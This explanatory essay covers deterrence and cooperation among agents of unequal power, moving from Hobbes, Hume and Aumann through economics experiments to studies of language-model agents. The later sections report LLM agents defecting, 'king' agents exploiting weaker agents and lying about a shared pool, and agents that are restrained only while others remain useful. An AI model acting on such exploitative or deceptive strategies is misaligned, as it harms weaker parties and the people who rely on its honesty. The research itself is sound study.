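# Deterrence and cooperation among agents of unequal capability, and the effect of sudden capability gaps

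## What does restraint between unequal agents mean?

Agents that differ in power often leave one another alone. Small states survive for centuries beside large ones, and most people who could rob a weaker neighbour never try. One explanation is deterrence, in which an agent holds back from an act because it expects to lose more than it would gain. Strategists worked out much of the theory during the Cold War with nuclear weapons in mind, but it applies to any agents that can hurt one another and want some of the same things, whether they are people, firms, states or AI systems. Inequality makes deterrence harder, because the agents best able to take from others tend to have the least to fear from them.

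In a simple example, five agents, A to E, are ranked by power, with A at the top. Each holds some resources and could take from anyone below it if nobody interfered. There are no police. Why might C leave D alone?

C might refrain from robbing D for three reasons. D might be able to hurt C badly enough to spoil the theft, even while losing. A or B, which are stronger, might punish C afterwards. An agent about as strong as C might attack while C is busy with D or weakened by the fight. These reasons don't apply equally to every agent. A is the strongest, so it has only victims and peers to fear, and if B is far weaker than A, it has only victims to fear. E is the weakest, so it has nobody to rob, and its safety depends on whatever restrains the other four.

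*Capability* is what an agent is able to do, such as plan, build, persuade, attack or defend. *Power* is an agent's ability to win a conflict with others or to change what they get. The two usually rise together, but a software agent that plans superbly and runs on computers that someone else can switch off has considerable capability but little power. A *peer* is an agent close enough in power to make the outcome of a conflict uncertain. In a *graded ranking*, each agent is only somewhat stronger than the next one down, as with strengths of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between one agent and the next strongest. If a jump in capability raised the top agent's strength from 10 to 100, the other four would still form a graded ranking, with a very large gap above them.

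### When a threat deters

The political scientist Robert Jervis described deterrence as convincing someone that the punishment to expect from an action outweighs its expected value. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, quotes this definition among several others. As a formula, a threat deters when

*p* × *c* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that punishment follows, *c* is what the punishment costs the agent that suffers it, and *g* is the expected gain from taking.

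Suppose C could take 10 units from D but would lose 40 if B punished it. If C puts the chance of punishment at 30%, its expected loss is 12 and it leaves D alone. At 20% the expected loss is 8, and C takes the goods. The threshold is 10/40, or 25%. Damage that D does to C also counts toward C's expected loss. If D can reliably do 2 units of damage even in defeat, the expected loss from B's punishment only has to reach 8, and the threshold drops to 20%.

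D can also reduce the gain. Locks or fortifications that make the theft fail half the time cut *g* from 10 to 5, so C breaks even at a 12.5% chance of punishment. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. According to *What Deters and Why*, some of the classic theorists thought denial was inherently more persuasive. An attacker can see a fortification, but it has to guess whether a threat of retaliation is sincere. In practice, most defenders use both.

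Whether C believes a threat is sincere also depends on who makes it. Deterrence is direct when D threatens C on its own behalf, and extended when B threatens C on D's behalf. Extended deterrence is usually harder, because few attackers doubt that a state will fight for its own territory, but many have convinced themselves that a distant protector would stay out. This is a problem for weak agents because they need protectors most.

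The quantities in the inequality are C's estimates, which may be wrong. The RAND study cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a leading case of a state that ignored strong evidence of the risks. The gain *g* is the difference between acting and not acting, so it can exceed the value of the goods when not acting looks bad. On the study's account, Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 mainly because they feared losing a client state, and this fear led them to play down the dangers. In the example, if C believes that leaving D alone will leave it 8 units worse off, the gain from taking rises from 10 to 18, and an expected punishment of 12 no longer deters C. Rapid shifts in power can create this sort of fear. A larger threat may even make things worse if C reads B's preparations as a sign that an attack is coming.

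This is one reason strategists distinguish general deterrence, which discourages an agent with no pressing wish to attack, from immediate deterrence, which has to stop an agent already close to attacking. A modest threat may be enough for general deterrence but useless in a crisis.

### One encounter or many

So far *p* has been just a number, but someone has to decide to punish, and punishing usually uses up resources or hurts the punisher. Why would B use its resources on D's behalf, or D make its own defeat more painful? Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful here largely for working out when a threat is believable.

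Robert Aumann used a small game to explain restraint between unequal agents in his Nobel lecture in economics, *War and Peace* (Aumann, 2005). Rowena decides how to divide some money, and at the same moment Colin decides whether to accept the division or wreck it.

| | Colin acquiesces | Colin punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena divides evenly** | 10 each | 0 each |
| **Rowena divides greedily** | Rowena 100, Colin 1 | 0 each |

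If they play only once, Colin does better by acquiescing, however Rowena divides, because he gets 10 or 1 instead of 0. Rowena can see this, so she divides greedily. Colin's weapon could wipe out everything she gains, but it doesn't deter her because using it would leave him worse off.

A *repeated game* is the same game played over and over by the same players, who remember what happened. Now Colin can adopt a rule: acquiesce as long as Rowena divides evenly, and punish for ever if she once divides greedily. Whether this restrains her depends on how likely the interaction is to continue. Call the probability of another round *q*. Dividing evenly for as long as the game lasts is worth 10/(1 − *q*) to Rowena on average, while one greedy division followed by permanent punishment is worth 100. Even division pays better when *q* is above 0.9, which means an expected length of more than ten rounds.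 (Aumann puts the same threshold as a discount rate of 10% per round. Mathematically it makes little difference whether future rounds are uncertain or the players merely care less about them.)

Colin's rule relies on a threat that he would do better not to carry out. Once Rowena has been greedy, punishing her for ever gives him 0 each round, while he could get at least 1 by giving in. If she expects him to give in, the threat won't deter her. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a concept due to the economist Reinhard Selten, is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating, whatever has happened so far. This rules out threats like Colin's, because each threat must still be worth carrying out when it is time to act on it.

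Aumann and Lloyd Shapley showed how to fix the rule for patient players. Colin punishes only until the greedy division has become a loss for Rowena. She gained 90 over the even split and loses 10 in every round of punishment, so nine rounds cancel the gain and a tenth puts her behind. If Colin fails to punish her, Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily. Anyone who skips a punishment becomes the next target, so each player has a reason to carry out penalties that lower their own payoff at the time.

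This example depends heavily on Colin's ability to destroy everything, because patience makes his threat credible but doesn't increase the damage he can do. If he could only reduce Rowena's 100 to 60, she would divide greedily in every round, however long the game lasted, since 60 is still far better than 10.

Restraint can also fail when both players know when the game will end, because they can reason by *backward induction*, working out the last move first, then the one before it, and so on back to the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry takes an early example from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would gain from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens second knows that his neighbour, once helped, has no reason to return the favour. So he doesn't help, nobody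 helps him, and both lose their harvests. In Rowena's game, if both players know that round 20 is the last, Colin has no reason to punish in round 20, so Rowena will be greedy in that round whatever happened earlier. Nothing done in round 19 can then affect round 20, so the same reasoning applies to round 19, and so on back to round 1. This can happen even without a definite last round, as long as both players can foresee a date after which the future is too unlikely, or too short, to outweigh an immediate gain.

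People don't behave quite like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of fixed length, people cooperate about as much as in games with no announced end, except in the final few rounds. The induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and that the other is certain too, and to remain certain even after many rounds in which the other has done what the theory rules out. A little doubt is enough to sustain cooperation for most of the game. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because restraint would then depend on agents being somewhat confused about each other, and better reasoners might be less confused.

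### Peace, survival and fair terms

People who ask whether the strong will spare the weak may be asking whether the two sides will avoid fighting, whether the weak will survive, or whether the weak will get fair terms. Fair terms can mean, roughly, what the weak would have got if neither side could coerce the other. Arguments about deterrence often establish only that the two sides will not fight, and then assume the other two outcomes.

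Rowena's single round is already a counterexample, since nobody fights and Colin survives, but the split is 100 to 1. An agent can also fail to survive without a fight. Suppose E needs 4 units a month to survive and has an income of 5, and D demands 3. If E resists, D destroys the whole income. If E complies, it keeps 2 a month and can live off its savings for a while. E complies and does not survive once its savings run out, yet an observer counting battles would record an entirely peaceful relationship.

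Repeating the game does not by itself produce an even split. Under what Aumann calls the Perfect Folk Theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain either the even split or the greedy one as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Rowena takes 100 every time and Colin accepts 1 every time, neither gains by changing course alone. Both outcomes are peaceful, and something else, such as custom, bargaining skill or an outside party, has to select between them. Students of deterrence make a related point about states, that a defender who avoids war by conceding everything the attacker wanted has not deterred the attacker.

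### From Hobbes and Hume to AI

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are equal enough that anyone can be a danger to anyone else. He wrote that the weakest man can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy" with others in the same danger. But people of equal ability also have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Hobbes thought the safest course for each was to strike early and master as many others as possible, until no remaining power could threaten him. The ability to do harm thus gives others a reason for restraint and also a reason to attack first. Hobbes's remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everybody in awe. He counted as war any period in which the willingness to fight is plain, even if there is no battle, and he described kings as standing like gladiators with their weapons pointed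 at each other.

A century later Hume asked what would happen if the equality were missing. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold property only by our permission. We would command and they would obey, leaving nothing to fight about. There would be peace without fair terms, and the weaker side's survival would depend on the stronger side's kindness. Hume was not very confident in that kindness. He remarked that Europeans' superiority over the Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

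Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, reads the passage as a modified Hobbesian condition, which Hume added to his earlier circumstances of justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Baier also raises the obvious objection that those too weak to join the bargain may still benefit from it. Children, for example, take no part in making the laws, yet the rules that adults agree on may give them rights. Baier therefore prefers a more charitable reading, on which the powerless cannot *depend* on the rules of the powerful to cover them. This seems right, and it is a weaker claim than the one Hume is often taken to make. The strong may protect the weak for reasons of their own, but that protection may end if those reasons lapse.

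Hobbes's premise is close enough to true among adult humans that Hume's creatures could remain mostly a thought experiment, though Baier thinks Hume had the position of women in mind. AI systems could fall outside this narrow range of strength, which has revived the question. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field devoted to helping humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The skills they listed include understanding what other agents want and can do, and making commitments that others will believe. They also warned that some of these skills are close to those used for coercion. For example, an agent that can make a believable promise can presumably also make a believable threat.

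In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies theories of war to AI and argues that they are useful only within a range of capabilities. He argues that AIs much weaker than humans would pose little danger, while the strategic models would stop applying to AIs dramatically stronger than humans, as they do to people who step on ant-hills, because conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap grows. There is a wide range between these extremes in which each side can still hurt the other and so has reason to weigh the consequences of conflict. Even in that range, estimates of *p* or *c* may be poor because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and they could soon be out of date because those capabilities may grow in jumps.

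Goldstein's ant-hill comparison involves only two sides. With five agents, E might be unable to do anything to C and still be safe from C, if B would punish C for stealing from E and C knows it. Humans among much stronger AIs could be in E's position.

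## Can a weaker agent hold back a stronger one on its own?

Suppose that A, B and E are gone, leaving only C and the weaker D. D can restrain C by withholding something C benefits from, or by harming C. A threat to withhold is usually easier to believe. Aumann's Colin would have done better to give in than to carry out his threat, whereas an agent that stops helping a cheat also saves the effort or resources that helping would take. But withholding only works if D has something C wants, and C may want less from D as it grows more capable.

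### How much the weak must have to offer

*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models two individuals who meet repeatedly and decide in each round whether to help the other at a cost *c*. Help from the strong individual is worth (1 + *a*)*b* to the weak one, while help from the weak individual is worth (1 − *a*)*b* to the strong one. The number *a* runs from 0 towards 1 and measures the inequality of power, meaning here the ability to change what others get. After each round, the two meet again with probability *w*. When both help, they gain 2*b* in total before costs, whatever the value of *a*, so inequality changes only how they share the gain.

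This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting (refusing to cooperate), although both would usually prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Individuals in the model either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last.

Colnaghi and colleagues used replicator equations, which describe how a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than the alternative. Let *x* be the share of strong individuals who play tit-for-tat and *y* the share of weak ones who do. A strong reciprocator who meets a weak reciprocator nets (1 − *a*)*b* − *c* in every round, for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. If it meets a defector instead, it loses *c* once and then stops helping. A strong defector takes (1 − *a*)*b* from a weak reciprocator in the first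 round and gets nothing afterwards. Subtracting the defector's average payoff from the reciprocator's gives the rate at which reciprocity spreads among the strong:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × { [*w*/(1 − *w*)] × [(1 − *a*)*b* − *c*] × *y* − *c* }

The equation for the weak has the same form, with 1 + *a* instead of 1 − *a* and with *x* and *y* swapped. Now suppose that everybody reciprocates, so *y* = 1. The strong will go on reciprocating only if the expression in braces is positive, which means that *w*[(1 − *a*)*b* − *c*] must exceed *c*(1 − *w*). The two terms in *wc* cancel, leaving

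*w* > *c* / ((1 − *a*)*b*)

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Inequality *a* | Strong agent's net gain per round of mutual help | Strong agent's gain from defecting once | Chance of meeting again that the strong agent needs | Chance that the weak agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | above 1/3 | above 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | above 2/3 | above 2/9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1 | no chance is high enough | above 1/5 |

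At *a* = 2/3, C gains exactly as much from D's help as it gives up by helping D, so C loses nothing when D withdraws, however long they expect to deal with each other. In general this happens at *a* = 1 − *c*/*b*. As inequality grows, the weak agent becomes more willing to cooperate because it receives so much, and the strong agent is the one who stops cooperating.

Clearing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because a population of defectors is stable at every value of *a* and *w*. The same equation gives the share of potential partners who must reciprocate before reciprocating does better than defecting. If *w* is 0.9, that share is about 6% when power is equal. At *a* = 0.5, the strong need about 22% of the weak to reciprocate.

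The model assumes that helping costs the strong and the weak the same, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. A very capable agent might be able to help, or hold back, at almost no cost to itself. If C's cost at *a* = 2/3 were 0.1 instead of 1, a one-in-ten chance of meeting again would be enough to keep it cooperating. But if the cost of sparing D is whatever C could have made from D's resources, it may well rise with C's capability. Whether D can hold C back therefore depends on how what D can offer compares with C's cost of restraint, not on the size of the gap alone.

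### If the strong might later be weak

Colnaghi and colleagues also considered populations in which power changes from one meeting to the next, so that each individual is as likely to be strong as weak. Individuals could now choose tit-for-tat or constant defection separately for equals, superiors and inferiors, which makes eight combinations.

This flexibility was of little use in the prisoner's dilemma. A few mixed strategies were stable once everybody had adopted them, but they almost never spread in finite populations. Natural selection favoured defecting against everybody when repeat meetings were rare and reciprocating with everybody when they were common.

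The results were different in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and both can get home if at least one of them digs. They split the work if both dig, but a lone digger is still better off than if nobody digs. Refusing to dig is therefore a poor threat, since the driver who refuses may stay stuck too. When the chance of meeting again, *w*, was low to middling, the winning strategy was to reciprocate with equals and superiors and to defect against inferiors. Under this strategy, the weaker driver starts by digging while the stronger one stays in the car, and each driver is the stronger one some of the time. At higher values of *w*, reciprocating with everybody won again. In both games, average cooperation fell as *a* rose.

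Exploitation in the snowdrift game is tolerable because the players swap roles. But an agent with a lasting lead can always stay in the car while weaker agents dig. When ranks are fixed, full cooperation in the snowdrift game requires the same condition as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Considering only tit-for-tat and constant defection is less limiting than it looks. Colnaghi and colleagues argue that if tit-for-tat can't displace constant defection, no other cooperative strategy can, provided that agents make no mistakes and using tit-for-tat carries no extra payoff penalty. Leaving out punishment is a more serious limitation, because D can do nothing to C except stop helping.

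### Withholding and extortion among people

An earlier experiment fits the prediction that the strong will be the ones to leave. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had people play 40 rounds with the same partner. In some pairs both players had high payoffs, in some both had low payoffs, and in the rest one player had high payoffs and the other low. Cooperation was significantly lower in the unequal pairs. Players with the low payoffs were more likely to defect after a round of mutual cooperation, while those with the high payoffs more often started cooperation. The low earners are the strong players in Colnaghi's sense, because their partners depend on them more than they depend on their partners.

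A strong agent may also stay in the relationship and demand better terms. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortionate strategy cooperates just often enough that the other player always gains by cooperating more, while the extortioner takes most of each gain. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortioner or a generous partner. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which reduced their own earnings somewhat and the extortioners' earnings more. As a result, the extortioners earned less than the generous partners did, though still more than every one of their human opponents.

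The players in that experiment had similar options. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extortionate strategies readily emerge once people differ in strategic power, such as in their ability to choose a partner. If C can replace D but D can't replace C, D's refusal to cooperate does C little harm.

*Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an experiment with a more open form of extortion. One player in each pair demanded money from the other, who could pay or refuse, and the first player could then punish a refusal. The game had a fixed number of rounds, and punishing in the last round gained nothing, so backward induction implies that the threat isn't credible and the weaker player won't pay. But the players making demands punished more often and more harshly as they gained experience, and most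 of the others paid. People's willingness to carry out threats at a loss can therefore help Rowena as well as Colin.

### Punishing a stronger partner

D's other option is to do harm. How much harm it must be able to do is partly an empirical question. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied how much income each unit spent on punishment destroyed. In their public goods game, players contributed to a common fund that benefited everybody, and each was tempted to let the others pay. Contributions rose steadily as punishment became more effective, and players contributed nearly everything when its effectiveness was high. Below a certain effectiveness, punishment couldn't stop contributions from falling over time, and the option to punish could even leave players worse off.

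All of those players had equal power to punish. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) gave the two players in a prisoner's dilemma unequal power to punish. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner had cooperated. Also punishing them brought no further benefit and sometimes made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

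One possible explanation was that players could only cooperate fully or not at all, which left little room for a punished player to improve. Bone, Wallace and colleagues therefore let players choose a cooperation level from 0 to 5 seconds in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016). Both players earned 1 unit per second until the less cooperative one stopped. That player also received a bonus of 6 units, which the two split if they stopped together. After each round, either player could spend 1 unit on punishment, which took 1 unit from the partner if the punisher was weak and 6 if the punisher was strong. The 120 participants, mostly students, each played 50 rounds with a partner of their own type and 50 with one of the other type.

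A player gains 2 units by stopping one second before their partner instead of at the same time. By the condition *p* × *c* > *g* from the previous section, a fine of 6 deters a purely selfish player from doing this if it is imposed more than a third of the time, while a fine of 1 can't deter them even if it is always imposed. Strong players punished less cooperative weak partners 41% of the time, for an expected fine of about 2.5. Weak players punished less cooperative strong partners 14% of the time, for an expected fine of 0.14. The expected fine was therefore large enough to deter a selfish weak player, but far too small to deter a selfish strong one.

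Strong players still cooperated with weak partners, at a median level of 3.24 seconds, compared with 3.32 for the weak players in those pairs. Bone and colleagues suggest that the strong may have cooperated because they expected their partners to cooperate. But players of both types cooperated more when their partner was strong. Weak players had a median of 2.51 seconds with weak partners, and strong players had a median of 3.85 with strong ones. This suggests that the possibility of a heavy fine had some effect, although the statistical support for the pattern is moderate.

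Players were no more likely to raise their cooperation level in the round after a partner actually punished them, whatever their own strength or their partner's, and they often retaliated. (Colnaghi and colleagues cite this experiment as a case in which unequal power to punish promotes cooperation, but Bone and colleagues concluded that punishment from strong players did not increase it.) Weak players facing strong partners also skipped 7% of rounds, compared with 1% or 2% for everyone else, and were more likely to skip a round after being punished.

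The stakes were tiny, since a unit was worth two pence. Bone and colleagues contrast this with cleaner fish, which often work in mixed-sex pairs, eating parasites off larger fish. The bigger male chases the female if she cheats by biting the fish they are cleaning, and she then behaves better. The female never punishes the male, perhaps because a fight with him could be fatal. People might also be less ready to punish a stronger partner who could do more than take 12 pence from them.

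*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports an experiment in which groups with unequal power to punish cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average power. Groups of four played a public goods game in which one member could punish more effectively than the other three. The experiment had four versions with different degrees of inequality, and two with equal members for comparison. Nikiforakis and colleagues had seen reasons to expect either more or less cooperation from unequal groups. A strong member could discipline free riders without waiting for others to share the cost, but also had less to fear and might free ride, and others might follow that example. In the experiment, the strong members contributed about as much as the weak, punished more and earned more.

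This finding is more encouraging for the group than for D. Three weak members can each fine the strong one, and the strong member gains whenever its punishments raise the others' contributions. Third parties can restrain C through punishment in ways that D can't, but with only two players, only D can fine C.

### When inequality helps

The models and experiments so far mostly varied one kind of inequality at a time. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) varied two in a repeated public goods game. Players could differ in endowment (the income they receive each round) and in productivity (the factor by which the game multiplies their contributions before dividing the result equally).

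Take two players with endowments *e*₁ and *e*₂ and productivities *r*₁ and *r*₂. If player 1 contributes everything, it gets back *r*₁/2 of each unit, so keeping its endowment for one round gains it (1 − *r*₁/2)*e*₁. The worst that player 2 can do in return is to stop contributing, which costs player 1 *r*₂*e*₂/2 in every later round. Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if

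*w* × *r*₂*e*₂/2 ≥ (1 − *r*₁/2)*e*₁

and the same holds with the players swapped, where *w* is again the chance of another round. They tested five combinations of endowment and productivity. The last column of the table follows from the condition.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest chance of another round that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
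| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned: the more productive player is richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned: the more productive player is poorer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none is high enough |

When productivities are equal, a richer player gains more by not contributing and loses less if the other player retaliates, like the strong agent in Colnaghi's model. If both productivities are 1.6 and one player has more than four fifths of the total endowment, full cooperation is impossible however long the game lasts. But a more capable player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 95% of whatever it contributes, so it loses little by cooperating even when it is rich. With these productivities, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 69% of the total endowment.

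Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online, and between 39 and 42 pairs completed each treatment. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance of occurring. The aligned pairs generated a larger surplus than pairs in any of the other four treatments, including full equality. Most rich players in the aligned pairs contributed the same fraction of their endowment as their partner, and so gave three times as much. In the misaligned pairs, the rich player often gave only as much as the poor player, and cooperation broke down quickly.

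A large gap in both wealth and ability can be compatible with cooperation as long as the weaker side still has enough to withdraw, but an extreme gap never is. Even moderate inequality can make it less obvious what each side should do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, Xiaomin Wang, Marta Couto and Christian Hilbe found that unequal players tend to start with mismatched expectations, which delays coordination, although they still clearly prefer fairness.

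### Language models in unequal positions

People may bring habits of fairness to laboratory experiments that an AI system would lack. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Repeating the games led to some cooperation, but much less when the models' partners kept changing. The most effective mechanisms were contracts with payments that depend on the outcome and mediators that players can let decide for them, but both go beyond what D can do alone.

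Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents cooperated more in longer interactions. One of their games was a Cournot game, in which competitors choose quantities and the total determines the price. An agent with valuation *b* that chooses quantity *x* earns *x*(*b* − *X*), where *X* is the total quantity. If both agents have a valuation of 15 and each maximizes only its own payoff, they settle on quantities of 5 and earn 25 each. If both choose 3.75 instead, they earn about 28 each. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro reached 3.75 within five rounds, through a series of concessions. When the experimenters made one agent choose a larger quantity, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first backed down. Cooperation faded as the last round approached.

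Yao and colleagues then made the valuations unequal. The agents kept matching each other's quantities when the gap was small, but each played its selfish best response when the gap was large. The change between the two patterns was sudden. Yao and colleagues give no figure for the gap at which it happened, but they infer from the agents' written reasoning that an agent stops matching when the profit it sacrifices exceeds some tolerance.

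The payoffs alone suggest that cooperation could break down early. If the stronger agent has a valuation of 15, it can earn at most about 28.1 when both agents choose the same quantity. Once its rival's valuation falls below about 14.1, a gap of only 6%, it earns more than that in the selfish equilibrium. Equal restraint would then benefit only the rival. Both could still gain by cutting their selfish quantities by the same proportion, with the stronger agent keeping the larger share. Cooperation therefore broke down while unequal terms could still have made both better off than competing. Agents that insist on equality, or can't communicate well enough to find an unequal deal, may fail to reach any deal.

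*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent more power through the rules of the game. Its simulation, SovSIM, adapts an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which groups of four people played a single round. In SovSIM, four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and each can take up to $30 a round. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. Otherwise, what remains doubles, up to $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains, so taking more always earns it more within that round.

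Borah compared four conditions. In the equal condition, all four agents choose at once. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth condition, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. The table shows in how many of five runs the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models.

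| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. With five runs per model and condition, a difference of one or two runs means little, but the large drop under a king is still clear, as is the variation between models. Gemini-3.1-Flash also survived every run with a king, and the king took on average only 15% of what the others had left.

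A selfish king had an excellent reason for restraint, so this doesn't prove that the strong will exploit the weak whenever the weak can't punish them. The subordinates had no means of punishment, and they couldn't talk to each other or form a coalition, but a king who emptied the pool would lose its own future earnings. Suppose the three subordinates take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes $15 earns 20 that round, and the pool grows back to $120. A king who takes the whole $75 earns 25, and the game is over. Restraint for 12 rounds earns about 240. By taking everything in the first round, the king would gain 5 at once but lose about 220 over the other 11 rounds, 44 times as much. That loss was certain, and it didn't depend on anybody's willingness to punish.

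Many of the kings were greedy anyway. With GPT-4o-mini in all four roles, the king took an average of 96% of what remained, and every run ended after one round. The group's total earnings fell from 1,032 among equals to 42, so even a king who got all of it earned far less than an ordinary member of the equal group. Yet when Borah asked the six models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan with a higher total, they answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how some models behave when they can take everything than of whether the weak can deter a strong agent that calculates well. A threat from D would probably have done little to restrain a king who ignored a loss this large.

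The more careful kings are arguably more informative about deterrence. Their prompts included the number of rounds remaining. In the surviving runs that Borah examined in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. A selfish agent would behave this way if only the future value of the relationship restrained it, which suggests that the subordinates were safe for as long as they were useful to the king.

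In both Borah's simulation and the Cournot game, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. The inequality came from rules and payoffs, so neither experiment tested what happens when a more capable agent can out-plan or deceive a weaker one. The models in Borah's study date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Subordinates might not punish even if they were given a way to. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports on public goods games in which language models could join an institution that let members pay to sanction one another. Models trained to reason at length cooperated less than the others, and by Borah's account they tended to opt out of costly punishment and free ride. The models they declined to punish were their equals, whose retaliation they had no special reason to fear.

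## Can punishment passed down the ranks protect the weak?

If D can do little to C on its own, D's safety may depend on B. Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, which is why Colin's threat against Rowena failed. But B is stronger than C, so it can punish C by taking C's resources, which it would like to have anyway. The hard part is getting B to leave C alone when C has behaved well.

### A line of civilizations

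In this example, civilizations discover one another in order of increasing strength. E comes first, then D discovers E, C discovers D, and so on. Each newcomer can spare or exploit the civilization it finds. Sparing gives each side 2, while exploiting gives the stronger side 3 and the weaker side 0. A civilization in the middle of the line has two encounters, first as the stronger side and later as the weaker, and its total depends on both.

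| What C does to D | What B then does to C | C's total |
|---|---|---|
| Spares | Spares | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Exploits | Spares | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Spares | Exploits | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Exploits | Exploits | 3 + 0 = 3 |

If B ignores what C did, C gains 1 by exploiting D. The same is true all along the line, so universal exploitation is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every civilization in the middle gets 3.

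They could all get 4 through *retaliation passed down the ranks*, a rule under which each agent treats a weaker one the way the weaker one treated those below it. E has had nobody to mistreat, so D spares it. C spares D because D spared E, and B will spare C because C spared D. C gets 4 if it spares D and 3 if it exploits D, so it leaves D alone even though D is helpless. If C exploits D anyway, B needs no extra incentive to punish C, because exploiting C immediately gets B 3 instead of 2.

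The rule needs careful wording, though, because B will have a superior too. If A just copies what B did, B gets 3 + 0 = 3 by punishing C and 2 + 2 = 4 by forgiving it, so B should forgive. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) makes this point about a game with the same structure, where copying one's predecessor is an equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. A must therefore excuse B for exploiting an exploiter. B then gets 3 + 2 = 5 by punishing and 4 by forgiving, so B does better by punishing even when it looks ahead. This version of the rule gives a second subgame-perfect equilibrium that is much better for nearly everybody.

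In a cruder version, the grim trigger, everyone exploits forever once anyone has done so. This is also subgame perfect, but a single offender ends the protection of every later civilization.

### How likely does punishment have to be?

Let *q* be the chance that a stronger civilization comes and applies the rule to C. If nobody comes, or if the newcomer ignores C's past, C's conduct makes no difference to its later payoff. Sparing D is then worth 2 + 2*q* to C, and exploiting D is worth 3, so restraint pays when

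2 + 2*q* ≥ 3, or *q* ≥ 1/2

This is the earlier condition for deterrence again, with a gain of 1 from taking and a punishment that costs 2.

A chance of one half is harder to reach than it may sound, because a stronger civilization has to arrive, find out what C did, and follow the rule. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, *q* is about 51%, just enough for C to hold back. At 75% each, *q* is about 42% and C exploits D.

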